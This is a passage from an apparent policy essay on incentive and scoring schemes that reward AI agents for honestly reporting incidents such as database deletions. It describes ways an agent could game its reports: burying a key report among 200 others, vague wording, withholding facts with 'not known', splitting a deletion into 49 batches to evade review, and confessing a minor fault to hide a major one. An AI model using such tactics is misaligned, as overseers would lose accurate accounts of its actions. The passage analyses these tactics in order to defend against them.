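Regulators could offer companies leniency for reporting promptly. Angelucci and Han, who model corporate crime, note that existing leniency schemes for companies often protect their employees as well. Schemes for employees who report are rare and do not systematically address the company's own penalty. An agent's report raises the same problem, because it may expose the company that receives it to penalties. A company that gets no credit for incidents its own agent discloses will have less reason to build an agent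 that discloses them.

Inside the company, executives should judge managers on an audited reporting rate, not on how few reports their agents file. A very low count is a reason to look more closely. At one New York police review meeting, executives asked a precinct officer how a team could have made 686 recordings and reported only one stop. At another, they disbanded a team that had reported no stops, a count they did not find credible.

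But some low counts are genuine. Another commander explained that the precinct was reducing violence with a focused approach that did not rely heavily on officers initiating encounters. If managers expected a penalty for low numbers alone, they could protect themselves by encouraging needless reports. A low count should therefore lead to an audit, with any penalty based only on the audit's findings.

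### Gaming the count and the wording

An agent that has learned to file reports may still learn to file bad ones. It can do this by relabelling, or by exploiting the number of reports, their wording or the reader's limited attention. A scoring rule can remove the benefit of each of these tactics in training, though every rule has a drawback.

Suppose an agent files 200 reports in a session, only one of which matters. It has technically reported the deletion, but nobody may notice. The developer can discourage this by charging a small amount, *c*, for each unnecessary report. If an omission costs *L* and the developer checks every action, an agent that thinks an action has a chance *q* of being reportable should file when

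*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

If the penalty is 5 points for an omission and 1 point for an unnecessary report, the agent should file whenever the chance that an action is reportable is above 17%. It will therefore not report an action with a 15% chance of being reportable, which is far too risky for a live database. If the penalty for an unnecessary report is only 0.05 points, the threshold falls to 1%, but 199 unnecessary reports still add up to a penalty of about 10 points. A small penalty is therefore enough to prevent a flood of unnecessary reports without discouraging much honest caution.

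Vague wording is harder to penalise than a false statement, because a sentence such as "some recent records may need a refresh" is not clearly false. The developer can instead ask a second model to answer fixed questions using only the report, such as which database the agent changed and how many records are still missing. The report earns one point for each correct answer, nothing for "not known", and loses two points for each wrong answer. Under this scoring, an agent should give a figure only if it is more than two-thirds sure, so it has no reason to invent one.

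The weakness of this rule is that an agent can withhold information without penalty by answering "not known". The developer can limit this by checking whether the answer was in the agent's context. In the deleted-table case, the agent had seen both row counts, so it could have calculated that 280 records were missing, and "not known" should count as wrong. This check makes scoring more work, since a person or program has to search the whole context for each answer. Agents may also learn to answer the fixed questions well and neglect everything else, so the developer should change some of the questions regularly.

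An agent can also split one event into several. Suppose only deletions of more than 1,000 rows are sent to a person for review. An agent could delete the 48,210 rows in 49 batches and file an accurate, minor report for each. If it earned a point for each accurate report, it would earn 49 points. To prevent this, the software should add up the losses from related actions, base the severity on the total, and reward the agent once for the whole incident.

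However, the software may group too much together. Two mistakes on the same table might have different causes, yet a report on one could appear to cover both. Requiring the agent to list every affected table and every cause would help, but it would make the form longer. A longer time window catches more splitting but also merges more unrelated events.

Finally, an agent might admit a small fault to hide a large one. It could report that it had forgotten to check the database name, for example, and leave out the deletion. This works if auditors relax once an agent has confessed to something. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several kinds of violation, and the result is a rule for how often to check each kind of report:

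Share to audit = (cost of admitting the worst act − cost of admitting the reported act) ÷ (maximum penalty − cost of admitting the reported act)

If the maximum penalty is 5, the rule gives these rates.

| What the agent reports | Cost of filing | Share to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20% |
| A minor incident | 0.25 | 16% |
| The most serious kind of incident | 1 | 0% |

At these rates, an agent that reports a minor incident to hide a serious one loses 1 point on average, the same as if it had admitted everything. Auditing slightly more often makes honesty the better choice. Admitting something minor therefore lowers the chance of an audit only slightly, from 20% to 16%. The company should also audit some of the reports in the last row. The 0% rate there assumes that someone who admits the worst has nothing left to hide, but an agent may admit a deletion and still play down its cause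 or effects.

Points for admitting minor faults should never offset the penalty for a serious omission. Otherwise, an agent could conceal a disaster and make up the lost points by reporting ten trivial faults. The drawback is that a single mistaken finding by an auditor could cancel the reward for an otherwise honest session. Checking findings a second time before imposing the largest penalties would reduce that risk, but it would leave auditors less time to find other omissions.
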